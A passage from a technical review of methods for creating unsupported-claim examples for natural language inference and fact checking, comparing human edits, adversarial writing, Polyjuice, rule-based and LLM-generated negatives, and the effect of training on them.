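Gardner and colleagues estimate that 1,000 examples take about a person-week to write, but the hours they list vary widely between datasets. DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, took 16 hours for 947 examples, or about a minute each. Film reviews took 70 hours for 588, or about seven minutes each. The average across the nine datasets with enough information to calculate it is about 3.4 minutes per example. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take about 57 hours, which is closer to a week and a half.

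Experts can make any edit they can think of, but some kinds of edit work on few sentences. For one of the ten datasets, the editors had to change which word a prepositional phrase attaches to. Only a small fraction of sentences allowed this, and each edit took 10 to 15 minutes.

### Counterfactually augmented data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, gave the editing to crowd workers. They took 2,500 pairs from SNLI, with the three labels equally common, and proceeded as follows:

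1. A worker rewrites the hypothesis twice, once for each label the pair does not have. The premise stays the same, and the worker makes no unnecessary changes.
2. In a separate task, a worker rewrites the premise in the same way and leaves the hypothesis alone.
3. Three other workers check each new pair. If they disagree, the researchers decide.
4. The researchers keep a pair only if all four of its rewrites are valid.

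Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data and kept 9,064 rewritten pairs. In one, the premise describes an older man with glasses raising his eyebrows. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts this, and a worker made the pair neutral by changing the hypothesis to "The man wears bifocals". The common kinds of edit they list include replaced entities, added details, changed numbers and negation. Role swaps are not on the list, probably because crowd workers don't often think of them.

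The cost of each human rewrite is unclear. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and they report about 4 minutes per revised sentence in pilot tests. If a revision is one rewritten sentence, 10,000 revisions with three checks each would have cost $11,000, but the whole study cost $10,778 and also covered film reviews. The figures fit better if a revision is one task in which the worker wrote both missing versions. Each rewrite would then have taken about 2 minutes and cost about 78 cents, including checks.

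The rewrites were hard for models of the time. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, correctly labelled 90.4% of the original pairs, 74.3% of those with a rewritten hypothesis and 54.3% of those with a rewritten premise. The researchers also intended the rewrites as training data, but *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found no gain over ordinary examples.

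### Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), workers write new claims rather than edit existing ones, and they use a model's answer to judge whether each claim is hard enough.

1. A worker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit.
2. A model labels the pair, and the worker sees its probabilities.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times later.
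4. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it may have failed, and two other people label the pair. A third person settles disagreements.
5. After each round, the researchers add the new examples to the training data, train a stronger model and start again.

The development and test sets contain only model errors that people confirmed. The table shows the model's error rate before and after that confirmation, the average time per confirmed example, and the RoBERTa model's score on each round's test set after training on all the data. Guessing would score 33%.

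| Round | Opponent | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Time per confirmed example | RoBERTa with the premise | RoBERTa without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 199 seconds | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 355 seconds | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | 17.5% | 8.6% | 284 seconds | 44.4% | 42.8% |

People confirmed 62% of the apparent model errors in the first round and about half in the later ones. This is expected, because choosing examples that a model gets wrong also favors examples with wrong labels.

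A linguist examined 500 of the confirmed examples from each round and marked only 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable. But many of them test something other than close reading, because 58% of the examined examples relied on outside knowledge or additional facts. Nie and colleagues give the example that nobody can reach the sea directly from Rwanda. Judging a structural edit of a drug claim requires no such knowledge, so a model could be good at one kind of example and poor at the other.

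The scores in the table are old, and newer ones are scarce. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) note that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported an NLI benchmark. They tested base models, which have had no training as assistants. Even the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, scored below 70% on round 3. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) attributes the shortage to a shift towards general reasoning benchmarks.

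*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) reports the most recent round-3 results. The six open models it tested, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, had macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the three labels) between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples in the prompt. The best result with examples was 66.8, from Gemma 3 27B. These models are far weaker than the best commercial systems of late 2026, so those systems may score much higher on round 3.

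### Polyjuice: a model writes and people label

Because people take longer to write sentences than to label them, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, had a model do the writing and left the labelling to people. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Some of the pairs are human edits, taken from the contrast sets and from the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, so Polyjuice partly imitates human editors. Others are paraphrases, sentences with words exchanged, and near matches that a program found in large text collections.

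Polyjuice takes a sentence and, optionally, one of eight control codes to specify the type of change and blanks to mark where the change should go. Without these instructions, the model chooses the type and location. The last column of the table shows whether the original sentence, taken as a premise, supports the new one.

| Code | Type of change | New version of "A dog is embraced by the woman" | Supported? |
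|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds or removes a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman | No |
| Quantifier | Changes a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman | No |
| Shuffle | Moves or swaps phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog | No |
| Lexical | Replaces one word or noun phrase | A dog is attacked by the woman | No |
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket | No |
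| Insert | Adds a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman | No |
| Delete | Removes a short phrase | A dog is embraced | Yes |
| Restructure | Changes the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman | No |

The "shuffle" code is meant for swapping roles, but the "restructure" example also reverses them, because the verb becomes active while the nouns stay in place. The codes control the model's output only loosely. With the negation code, one of the model's three best sentences contained the right kind of change for 47% of the test prompts, compared with 5% without codes. The quantifier code raised the rate from 50% to 56%.

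Polyjuice also edits a hypothesis without seeing the premise, so it could change "liver cells" to "kidney cells" in the drug claim only by chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Polyjuice lacks domain knowledge and can miss changes that depend on context.

Some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense, so the program filters for fluency. It scores both sentences with the original GPT-2 and drops the new one if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower, which on the usual natural-log scale means it is at least 22,000 times less likely. The limit is loose, and crowd workers still judged only 86% of the rewritten SNLI sentences likely to come from a native speaker.

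Finally, people decide the labels. A worker sees an original example with its label, then labels three rewrites and rejects any that don't read well. Two workers judge each rewrite, and it is kept only if they choose the same label and at least one considers it valid. The program picks rewrites that differ from those already chosen, so that workers don't label the same kind of change repeatedly.

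#### How hard the rewrites are

To build a contrast set, Wu and colleagues discarded every rewrite whose label matched the original's. This removed 40% to 63% of them, depending on the task. The team started mostly with entailment pairs because other labels were harder to change, which is also a practical reason to start from supported claims.

A RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI got 91.6% of the original NLI examples right and 72.3% of the rewritten ones. Its consistency, which the paper describes as getting both the original and the rewrite right, was 56.4%. If each original had only one rewrite, consistency would be at least 63.9%, because the model got only 8.4% of the originals and 27.7% of the rewrites wrong. Some originals must therefore have several rewrites.

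Wu and colleagues compare their Polyjuice results with expert-made contrast sets for classification tasks, on which accuracy fell by 9.8 points on average and consistency was about 64%. The NLI rewrites lowered accuracy by 19.3 points, about twice as much. This doesn't show that Polyjuice produces better edits than experts do, because the experts didn't edit an NLI dataset.

#### What they cost

The median worker took 10 seconds to label a rewrite. After removing unreliable workers and sentences that read badly, Wu and colleagues estimated that each finished NLI example took about 36 seconds of worker time, compared with about 2 minutes for a human rewrite. They paid workers $2.50 for about 15 minutes, so each finished example cost about 10 cents.

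The 70% time saving that Polyjuice reports is smaller if the label must change. If 40% to 63% of the finished examples keep their old label, each one with a new label takes 60 to 97 seconds. However, the 2 minutes for a human rewrite don't include the three checks that follow it. Polyjuice is clearly faster, but the exact ratio depends on which steps one counts.

Machine suggestions don't necessarily help people who write examples themselves. *CORE* (2022) paid crowd workers $0.75 for each MultiNLI example they edited and showed some of them three retrieved sentences as suggestions. That group's work was poor, which the paper attributes to the lack of a qualification test. Labeling examples is simpler than writing them and easier to check.

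#### Training on rewrites by Polyjuice and by people

Wu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on 20,000 SNLI pairs plus 1,574 examples that were either ordinary SNLI pairs, human rewrites from Kaushik and colleagues, or labelled Polyjuice rewrites. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test set | More SNLI pairs | Human rewrites | Polyjuice rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
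| MultiNLI, same kinds of text as in its training set | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| MultiNLI, other kinds of text | 86.6 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| Human rewrites of SNLI | 72.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| "Break", which tests single-word changes | 86.4 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| DNC, a challenge set | 54.5 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| Stress tests | 65.1 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 56.0 | 56.4 | 57.5 |

The Polyjuice rewrites did as well as the human ones on most test sets and better on DNC and the diagnostic set. Both kinds helped most on the challenge sets and made little difference on ordinary tests. The comparison isn't quite fair to the human editors, because part of Polyjuice's advantage may come from the choice of what to edit. In a pilot, random Polyjuice rewrites did no better than additional ordinary pairs, so Wu and colleagues placed the blanks on selected patterns, such as prepositions. For example, "His surfboard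 is beneath him" became "His surfboard is next to him". The crowd workers had no such targets.

### Which claims give themselves away

People leave clues to the label when they edit existing hypotheses, as they do when they write new ones. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier on the SNLI hypotheses alone. It correctly labeled 69% of the original test pairs and 53% of those with rewritten hypotheses, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label. When workers turned an entailment into a contradiction, "no" was among the words they added most often.

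On the pairs with rewritten premises, the same classifier got only 15%. These pairs keep the original hypothesis but change the correct label, so the old clue now leads to the wrong answer. Automatic methods could do the same, for example by keeping the claim "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in liver cells" and editing the premise to report no effect in liver cells. The claim would then appear with both labels, so a classifier could not infer the label from the claim alone, but the edited abstract would no longer report a real experiment.

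Adversarial writing doesn't remove the clues in the hypothesis either. Without the premise, RoBERTa scored between 43% and 50% on Adversarial NLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing. On rounds 2 and 3, it scored less than three points below RoBERTa with the premise. Nie and colleagues conclude that the examples were too hard for the models of the time, which could extract little from the premise.

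Wright and colleagues compared human and automatic negations of scientific claims on SciFact. A model that saw only the claim did well on the hand-written negations, but it scored near chance after training on those produced by KBIN, their method of replacing a medical term with a closely related one. This suggests that KBIN negations contain fewer clues to the label than human ones. However, if both tests used hand-written claims, the model may have learned patterns specific to KBIN that did not help on human text. Ruling this out would require testing the model on KBIN claims it had not seen.

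### The methods side by side

The table adds three automatic methods from earlier sections: BioNLI's rules, KBIN, and the language-model edits of ScienceJudge.

| Method | Source of the label | Evidence that labels are right | Evidence of difficulty | Cost | Edit types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets | Expert editors | Often a second annotator | Accuracy down 9.8 points on average on classification tasks | About 3.4 minutes of expert time per example | Anything an expert thinks of |
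| Counterfactually augmented data | Crowd workers | Three checks per pair, 9% discarded | BERT falls from 90% to 74% on new hypotheses and 54% on new premises | 2 to 4 minutes of writing, about a dollar per pair | Anything a worker thinks of, rarely role swaps |
| Adversarial NLI | Crowd workers | Two or three checks per pair, 3% to 4% debatable | Best original models under 50% on round 3 | 4.7 minutes on average per confirmed example | New claims, often dependent on outside knowledge |
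| Polyjuice | Crowd workers | Two workers agree | RoBERTa falls from 92% to 72% | 36 seconds, about 10 cents | Eight codes, with no access to the premise |
| BioNLI's rules | The rule | None | Recall of about 0.97 on role swaps, under 0.6 on antonyms | Almost nothing per example | Seven rules |
| KBIN | The rule | 90 of 93 claims don't follow from the original claim | Claim-only model near chance | Almost nothing per example | One replaced term |
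| ScienceJudge | The prompt | 94 of 100 edits valid | Not measured | Model fees, $43 for the whole project | Patterns from real mistakes |

The evidence for Polyjuice's NLI labels is weaker than it appears. One author compared 100 of the majority labels for sentiment with their own and agreed on 88%, but the paper reports no such check for NLI.

The methods that cost least per example have the weakest evidence for their labels, as one would expect.

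### Why the numbers don't rank the methods

It would be easy to read the difficulty column from top to bottom and declare a winner. The numbers measure different things, however.

The published results cover different kinds of examples. Rewrites by crowd workers and by Polyjuice carry all three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction), so a third of the pairs that Kaushik and colleagues produced are entailments. BioNLI's recall figures cover only negatives, which favours models that tend to reject claims.

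Some methods select for difficulty. The round 1 test set of Adversarial NLI contains only examples that the opposing BERT model got wrong, so that model's 0% score is a result of the selection procedure. The rewritten SNLI pairs were not selected this way, so BERT's drop from 90% to 74% is an estimate of how hard ordinary human edits are.

The models and texts also differ. The Polyjuice results come from a fully trained RoBERTa model on short sentences about photos, while the BioNLI results come from partially trained models on whole abstracts. Consistency scores aren't comparable either, because they fall as groups get larger, and the BoolQ contrast sets average nearly six questions each, including the original.

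Annotation times don't carry over from one field to another, either. Labelling a rewritten photo caption takes 10 seconds because anyone can picture the scene. An expert has to read an abstract before judging a claim about it, just as a writer has to read it before writing the claim. Longer premises take more time to read, so having a model write the claims saves a smaller share of the total time. Polyjuice's 70% saving is therefore probably too optimistic for biomedicine.

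Human labels are an imperfect standard for this comparison. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to relabel existing test sets, and the models disagreed with up to about 40% of the original labels. Experts then reviewed a sample and found a considerable number of errors in every dataset. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MultiNLI pairs on which the largest Llama model's answers had been marked wrong, and found that all of them were open to some interpretation.

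### An experiment that would settle it

A fair comparison would hold the premises, the claims, the models and the judges fixed, and vary only the method:

1. **Use the same supported claims.** Take 450 claims, half from biomedical abstracts and half from news or Wikipedia. Two experts first confirm that each premise really supports its claim.
2. **Request the same edits.** Each method produces one negative per claim, of a named type such as a role swap or a change of condition. An expert's role swaps then compete with a rule's. A method may decline, and the share of claims it declines measures its coverage. Adversarial writers need a separate comparison, since they write new claims.
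3. **Label blind.** Raters follow the audit protocol described earlier, with the negatives from all the methods mixed together and no sign of which method made which.
4. **Test models that had no part in the work.** None of them may have written, filtered or judged the examples. For each method, the report gives recall on the valid negatives, together with the share of supported claims that the model accepts.
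5. **Test for giveaways.** A strong language model sees each original claim next to its edited version, in random order and without the premise, and guesses which is unsupported. A result well above 50% means that the edit shows.
6. **Count the full cost.** Divide all the time and money, including checks and discarded attempts, by the number of valid negatives.

With 450 claims per method, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between 90% and 95% label validity, which needs about 435 examples per method. Smaller differences would need far more. The manual checks of BioNLI and ScienceJudge were too small to detect even a difference of that size.

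The time each method takes would probably matter most to someone building a dataset. Suppose that experts need 3.4 minutes to write and check a negative, and that a language model writes one almost instantly but each takes 2 minutes to check. Each valid negative from the model then takes about 2.2 minutes if 90% are valid and 4 minutes if 50% are. The model is faster than the experts when more than about 59% are valid. The rates reported for recent generators are well above that, so for most kinds of edit it already makes sense to do as Polyjuice did and have a model write the examples and people decide the labels. The edits most likely to fall below 59% are those with few valid cases, such as role swaps in which both directions have to be believable.

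## What training on generated negatives achieves

Developers use generated negatives to train models as well as to test them. A model trained on thousands of edited claims labelled "not entailed" can improve by comparing each claim with its premise more carefully, or by learning what edited claims look like. Either one raises its score on new edits made in the same way, but only careful comparison helps when a person or a chatbot writes an unsupported claim such as "Drug A inhibits enzyme B in kidney cells". Testing the trained model on errors from another source can therefore show which of the two it learned.

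### A few hundred inverted sentences

Min and colleagues report the most encouraging result. Models trained on MultiNLI tend to predict entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. HANS, the template-based test, contains many pairs where this shortcut fails. BERT trained on MultiNLI rejected only 28% of the unsupported HANS claims that use only words from the premise.

Min and colleagues considered two explanations. BERT might know too little about sentence structure, or it might know enough but have seen few MultiNLI examples in which structure decides the label. In the second case, a few such examples should be enough to make BERT use what it knows, and the benefit should extend to sentence types that the examples don't contain.

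To find out, they swapped the subject and object of MultiNLI sentences in which both were full noun phrases, then paired each sentence with its swapped copy and labelled the copy unsupported. They added 101, 405 (about 0.1% of the training data) or 1,215 of these pairs to about 297,000 ordinary ones and trained 15 models at each size. The 28% rose to 46%, 71% and 73%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Scrambling the words of both sentences and assigning random labels brought no reliable gain.

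The table gives the share of unsupported claims that the models rejected, for six of the constructions in HANS.

| Premise | Unsupported hypothesis | No added pairs | 405 pairs | 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 41% | 81% | 89% |
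| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 33% | 77% | 83% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 1% | 29% | 13% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 12% | 21% | 23% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned | The doctors resigned | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The second and third rows are the best evidence that the models learned something general, because training on plain swaps of subject and object improved their handling of quite different sentences. Their handling of passives did not improve, and a checker needs this ability to recognize that "Enzyme B is inhibited by drug A" does not support "Enzyme B inhibits drug A". Training on passive examples instead was no better, at 1%. The models also still accepted most claims that copy an unbroken stretch of the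 premise, as in the last two rows.

BERT also rejected more supported claims. Among those that reuse the premise's words, the share it accepted fell from 96% to 77% with 405 pairs. On this part of HANS, the measure d introduced earlier (the share of unsupported claims rejected, minus the share of supported ones rejected) still rose from 0.24 to 0.48. The models learned part of the distinction but also became more likely to reject claims in general.

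A set of 405 pairs that combined swaps with passives did better by this measure. Some of the passives were supported. Models trained on it rejected 64% of the unsupported claims and accepted 92% of the supported ones, which gives a d of 0.56. Min and colleagues prefer the pure swaps because their focus is on the unsupported claims, but the mixture better suits a builder who also wants true claims accepted.

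### Rule-made errors and real errors

HANS is artificial, but the checker FactCC was tested on real mistakes. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built its training data from sentences in CNN and Daily Mail articles, each supported by the article it came from. A program made more supported claims by translating sentences into another language and back, and unsupported ones by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing a negation. This produced 1,003,355 training examples, about half of them unsupported.

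They then tested BERT on 503 sentences that they had labelled themselves, taken from the output of ten summarization systems. Its balanced accuracy was 74% after training on the generated data, compared with 52% after training on either MultiNLI or FEVER. This is a large gain from data that took almost no work to produce. The comparison somewhat favours FactCC, though, because Kryściński and colleagues had removed the neutral examples from MultiNLI and FEVER, and a summary error is often a claim that the article neither supports nor contradicts.

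Another test paired a source sentence with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence, and FactCC ranked the correct one higher 70% of the time. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, later got 72% on this test with BERT trained on MultiNLI, and 82% with the newer model ELECTRA trained the same way. FactCC's advantage over models trained on ordinary inference data therefore depends on the test and on how well the comparison model is trained.

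#### What a model learns from swapped words

Goyal and Durrett also compared several ways to generate training data. Their checker judges individual dependency arcs rather than whole sentences. These arcs are the grammatical links between pairs of words, such as "inhibits" and its subject. The model can therefore learn exactly where the error is from a sentence with one wrong arc.

One dataset came from randomly swapping words of the same part of speech within a sentence and labelling every new arc unsupported. Another came from a paraphrasing model that wrote ten versions of each sentence, of which the lowest-ranked were used. An arc in these versions counted as unsupported if it did not appear in the original sentence, a reference paraphrase or the model's best version. Automatic and manual labels agreed for 82% of the arcs in 100 sentence pairs. The table gives the accuracy of a model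 trained on each kind of data.

| Training data | Test: word swaps | Test: paraphrasing errors | Test: synonyms | Test: invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 98.5% | 71.6% | 29.6% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrasing errors | 90.2% | 88.4% | 82.9% | 74.8% |
| Paraphrasing errors and synonyms | 90.5% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 73.9% |
| All of these except word swaps, plus invented content | 92.4% | 87.8% | 96.9% | 97.6% |

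The top row is the clearest case of a model recognizing the edit. Every arc in the synonym test is supported, so a score of 29.6% means the model rejected about 70% of the links in correct rewordings. On the paraphrasing errors, it did slightly worse than a program that always answers "supported", which gets 72.7%. The model had apparently learned to treat any changed link as wrong, which is always correct for word swaps but often incorrect elsewhere.

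#### When the errors come from another system

The paraphrasing errors look much better in that table, but the same automatic rule labelled both the training and the test examples. A year later, Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested checkers trained on each kind of data on real summaries. The checkers scored over 90% on held-out examples of the kind they had trained on. On real summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, most scored between 70% and 77%. On XSum, a collection of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, they scored between 51% and 54%, where guessing gets 50%.

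The researchers sorted the errors by type to find out why. On XSum, 60% of a strong summarizer's errors were invented content. On CNN and Daily Mail, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary said two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules take replacement names from the article, so they can't teach a model about invented names. They produced errors about who did what almost only by swapping pronouns.

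Human labels worked far better than generated negatives on XSum. The arc-based checker reached 78.7% when trained on 2,000 human-labelled summaries, although the generated sets were about 20 times as large. These labels marked which words were wrong, and a checker that learned only whether each whole summary was correct reached 65.6%. But the checker that reached 78.7% on XSum got only 55.9% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so human labels do not guarantee transfer either. The match between the errors in training and the errors in use seems to matter more than who produced them.

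### Edits that cover too little

Human edits can fail for a similar reason. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the earlier finding that crowd workers' rewrites of SNLI pairs are no better for training than ordinary pairs.

Suppose a builder makes every negative by changing "liver cells" to "kidney cells" in a supported claim. The original and the edit share the drug, the enzyme and the verb, so these words occur equally often with both labels. A model can learn to rely only on the kind of cell, and it will then accept "Drug A activates enzyme B in liver cells". Joshi and He prove for a simple linear model that such edits teach the model to ignore misleading features, but also to ignore every useful feature that the edits leave unchanged. If the edits cover too small a part of the useful features, the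 model does worse than one trained without edits.

To see whether this happens in practice, they sorted the rewritten SNLI pairs by type of edit. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type separately. The baseline was the same model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words added | Test: phrase replaced | Test: quantity changed | Test: negation | Test: words deleted |
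|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75% | 75% | 77% | 74% | 69% | 66% |
| Word replaced | 80% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 66% | 62% |
| Words added | 68% | 79% | 71% | 66% | 55% | 70% |
| Phrase replaced | 77% | 76% | 75% | 71% | 67% | 70% |

Models trained on replaced or added words beat the baseline on the type of negative they were trained on but usually did worse than it on other types. Training on added words lowered accuracy on negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of the others. But on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, training on replaced words also helped with other types, raising accuracy on changed quantities from 61% to 71%.

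Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose when they mixed in more types of edit while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Collecting more edits of the same kinds was less useful, since edited examples beat ordinary SNLI pairs only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT did about equally well with edited examples (60.2%) and ordinary pairs (59.7%), but RoBERTa, a better starting model, did worse with edited examples (70.0%) than with ordinary pairs (73.8%).

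Negation words are more closely tied to contradiction in the rewrites than in the original SNLI pairs. Joshi and He tested the models on MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The model trained on rewrites got 55.7% right, against 63.3% for the model trained on ordinary pairs.

### Aiming the edits at the shortcuts

*AutoCAD* is an attempt to get wider coverage without human labour. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, proceed in four steps:

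1. Train a classifier on ordinary data and find the words that most influence its prediction for each example.
2. Blank out those words, in the premise or the hypothesis.
3. Have a language model, T5, fill the blanks to suit a different label.
4. Keep the result only if the classifier predicts the intended label.

T5 learned the task by filling in blanked-out words in ordinary examples, given the correct label. It tended to ignore the label, so the researchers added a penalty for restoring the original words when given a wrong label. With the penalty, the share of edits that changed the label rose from 42% to 69%.

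Models were trained on 20,000 SNLI pairs, with or without one AutoCAD edit per pair, and tested on six sets from outside ordinary SNLI. The table gives their average accuracy, along with results for models trained on the human rewrites of Kaushik and colleagues.

| Model | No edits | Human rewrites | AutoCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 60.4% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
| BERT-large | 67.4% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
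| RoBERTa-base | 72.1% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% |

AutoCAD matched or beat the human rewrites, though it had the advantage of more examples. It gained 8 points for BERT-base, the weakest model, and between 1.5 and 5 points for the others. AutoCAD's last step has the same weakness as iFlip's test, because it discards valid edits that the classifier mislabels.

#### Keeping the claim and editing the premise

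Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, starts by looking for the phrases that give labels away. Each two-word phrase w gets a score for each label l:

score(w, l) = log(count of w with l) × log( P(l | w) / P(l) )

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in SNLI, always in a contradiction. Its score is the logarithm of that count, about 7.5, times 1.1, which gives about 8.2, the highest for that label. The logarithm matters because a standard measure, which multiplies by the count itself, ranks "in the" first.

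For hypotheses with phrases such as "nobody is", GPT-5 mini minimally edits the premise so that the label changes. The hypothesis stays the same, so "nobody is" now appears equally often in supported and contradicted claims. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judge each new pair, and both must accept it.

Training only on these pairs and their originals made the model, a small version of ELECTRA, perform worse on ordinary data. Román Jaimes therefore made ordinary SNLI pairs half of the final training mixture and drew a new random sample of them every epoch. The other half was split evenly between the edited pairs and their originals.

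| Training | Ordinary SNLI accuracy | Accuracy on originals and edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Then only originals and edits | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| Then a mixture with fresh SNLI pairs | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

The mixture kept the whole gain in consistency and lost only one point on ordinary data. The test has only 936 pairs, in 468 groups of two, and the same pipeline produced both the training and the test edits. That pipeline turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into either, so an edited premise never has the label "neutral". A model that learned to detect GPT-5 mini's style could therefore rule out that label. A classifier trained only on the premises would show whether this happens, but a test on edits by another model or by people would be better.

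The method also suits photo captions better than science. The judges assume that a caption describes everything in the photo, so they treat anything it doesn't mention as absent. But an abstract that doesn't mention heart cells doesn't show that a drug fails in them.

### Generated claims for long documents

Human-written training data is scarce for documents of several thousand words, so even imperfect generated data could help. In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) had GPT-4o summarize 600 documents (medical papers, government reports, meeting transcripts and stories) and write supported claims from the summaries. GPT-4o then made negatives by either adding a plausible detail that the document doesn't contain or contradicting the document through a negation, a wrong entity or a reversed argument. Annotators agreed with 97–99% of the labels in a sample of 540 claims, although they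 were checking labels already assigned.

The researchers trained two small open models on about 4,000 claims. Training on a mix of both kinds of negative generally worked better than training only on those with added details. The table gives the F1 scores of Llama 3.1 8B. UniSummEval contains real summary sentences, and FinDVer contains claims about long financial reports, a subject the training documents did not cover.

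| Training data | SynClaimEval's own test | UniSummEval | FinDVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial NLI, written by people | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Generated claims | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Training on generated claims worked slightly better on FinDVer than training on human-written ones, and training on both worked best. That test has only 700 claims, so differences of two points could be due to chance, but the 10-point gain over no training is probably real. On the real summary sentences, every kind of training lowered the score a little.

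Qwen 2.5 7B started with higher scores, and training mostly lowered them. Its score fell from 0.66 to between 0.60 and 0.62 on FinDVer and from 0.86 to about 0.8 on SynClaimEval's own test, but rose two or three points on UniSummEval. Generated data seems to help weaker models more than models that already check claims well.

### Hard negatives that do harm in search

The most direct evidence of harm comes from a related task, training search models. These models learn to place a query closer to a relevant document than to irrelevant ones, and the usual hard negatives are real documents that an existing system wrongly ranks high. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these with irrelevant documents written by a language model. They measured performance with NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first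 ten results.

Training on 15 real negatives per query gave an average score of 64.7 across four test collections. Training on generated negatives alone gave 1.7, so the model had learned almost nothing about relevance. Adding three generated negatives to the 15 real ones lowered the average to 63.1 and reduced the score on three of the four collections.

Zhang and colleagues found that the model had learned to spot generated text. When they mapped all the documents by meaning, about a quarter of the generated ones formed separate clusters. Early in training, these documents influenced the model about as much as the real negatives did. The model soon rejected them easily, but they kept shifting its updates in directions that had little to do with relevance. A model trained on BioNLI could also learn to spot generated text, because only the dataset's unsupported claims come from a program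 or a language model.

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, CausalNeg, that resembles a structural edit. It lists the requirements a document must meet to answer a query, then writes a new document that breaks exactly one of them. For a query about drugs that inhibit enzyme B in liver cells, this could be a passage about a drug that inhibits enzyme B in kidney cells. The prompt includes real documents as style examples. During training, an added term in the objective spreads the generated documents over a wide range of similarity scores, so that the score doesn't indicate which documents a language model wrote.

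The average score rose to 66.6, with gains on all four collections. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the score was 56.8 with real negatives alone, 57.1 without the careful edits, 57.6 without the added term that guards against recognizing edits, and 59.0 with the full method. The careful edits and the added term each helped a little, and they helped more together.

### Choosing a training mixture

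The experiments suggest starting with a small share of generated data. Min and colleagues needed only 405 pairs among 297,000. In the search study, generating negatives for a tenth of the queries gave more than a third of the gain from generating them for all. Román Jaimes used a share of one quarter and needed ordinary data alongside it to prevent damage. ScienceJudge did not improve with five times as many edits of the same kinds. A builder can increase the number in steps and stop when the model no longer improves on errors from another source or begins to reject more true claims.

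The balance between types of edit matters as much as the number of edits. A dataset like BioNLI mostly trains a model to notice role swaps. Capping the common types only partly solves this, since BioNLI's capped version mainly made BioLinkBERT more likely to reject any claim. Each type also needs edits that keep the claim true, such as swapping the roles and also making the verb passive.

An easy way to test transfer is to train on all types of edit but one, test on the missing type, and repeat this for each type. The comparison should be a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples, as in Joshi and He's experiment, because any extra data may help. Types that resemble each other have to be held out together. BioNLI's two role swaps differ only in their tags, so leaving out just one of them would not test transfer. The same test works for generators, by training on one model's edits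 and testing on another's.

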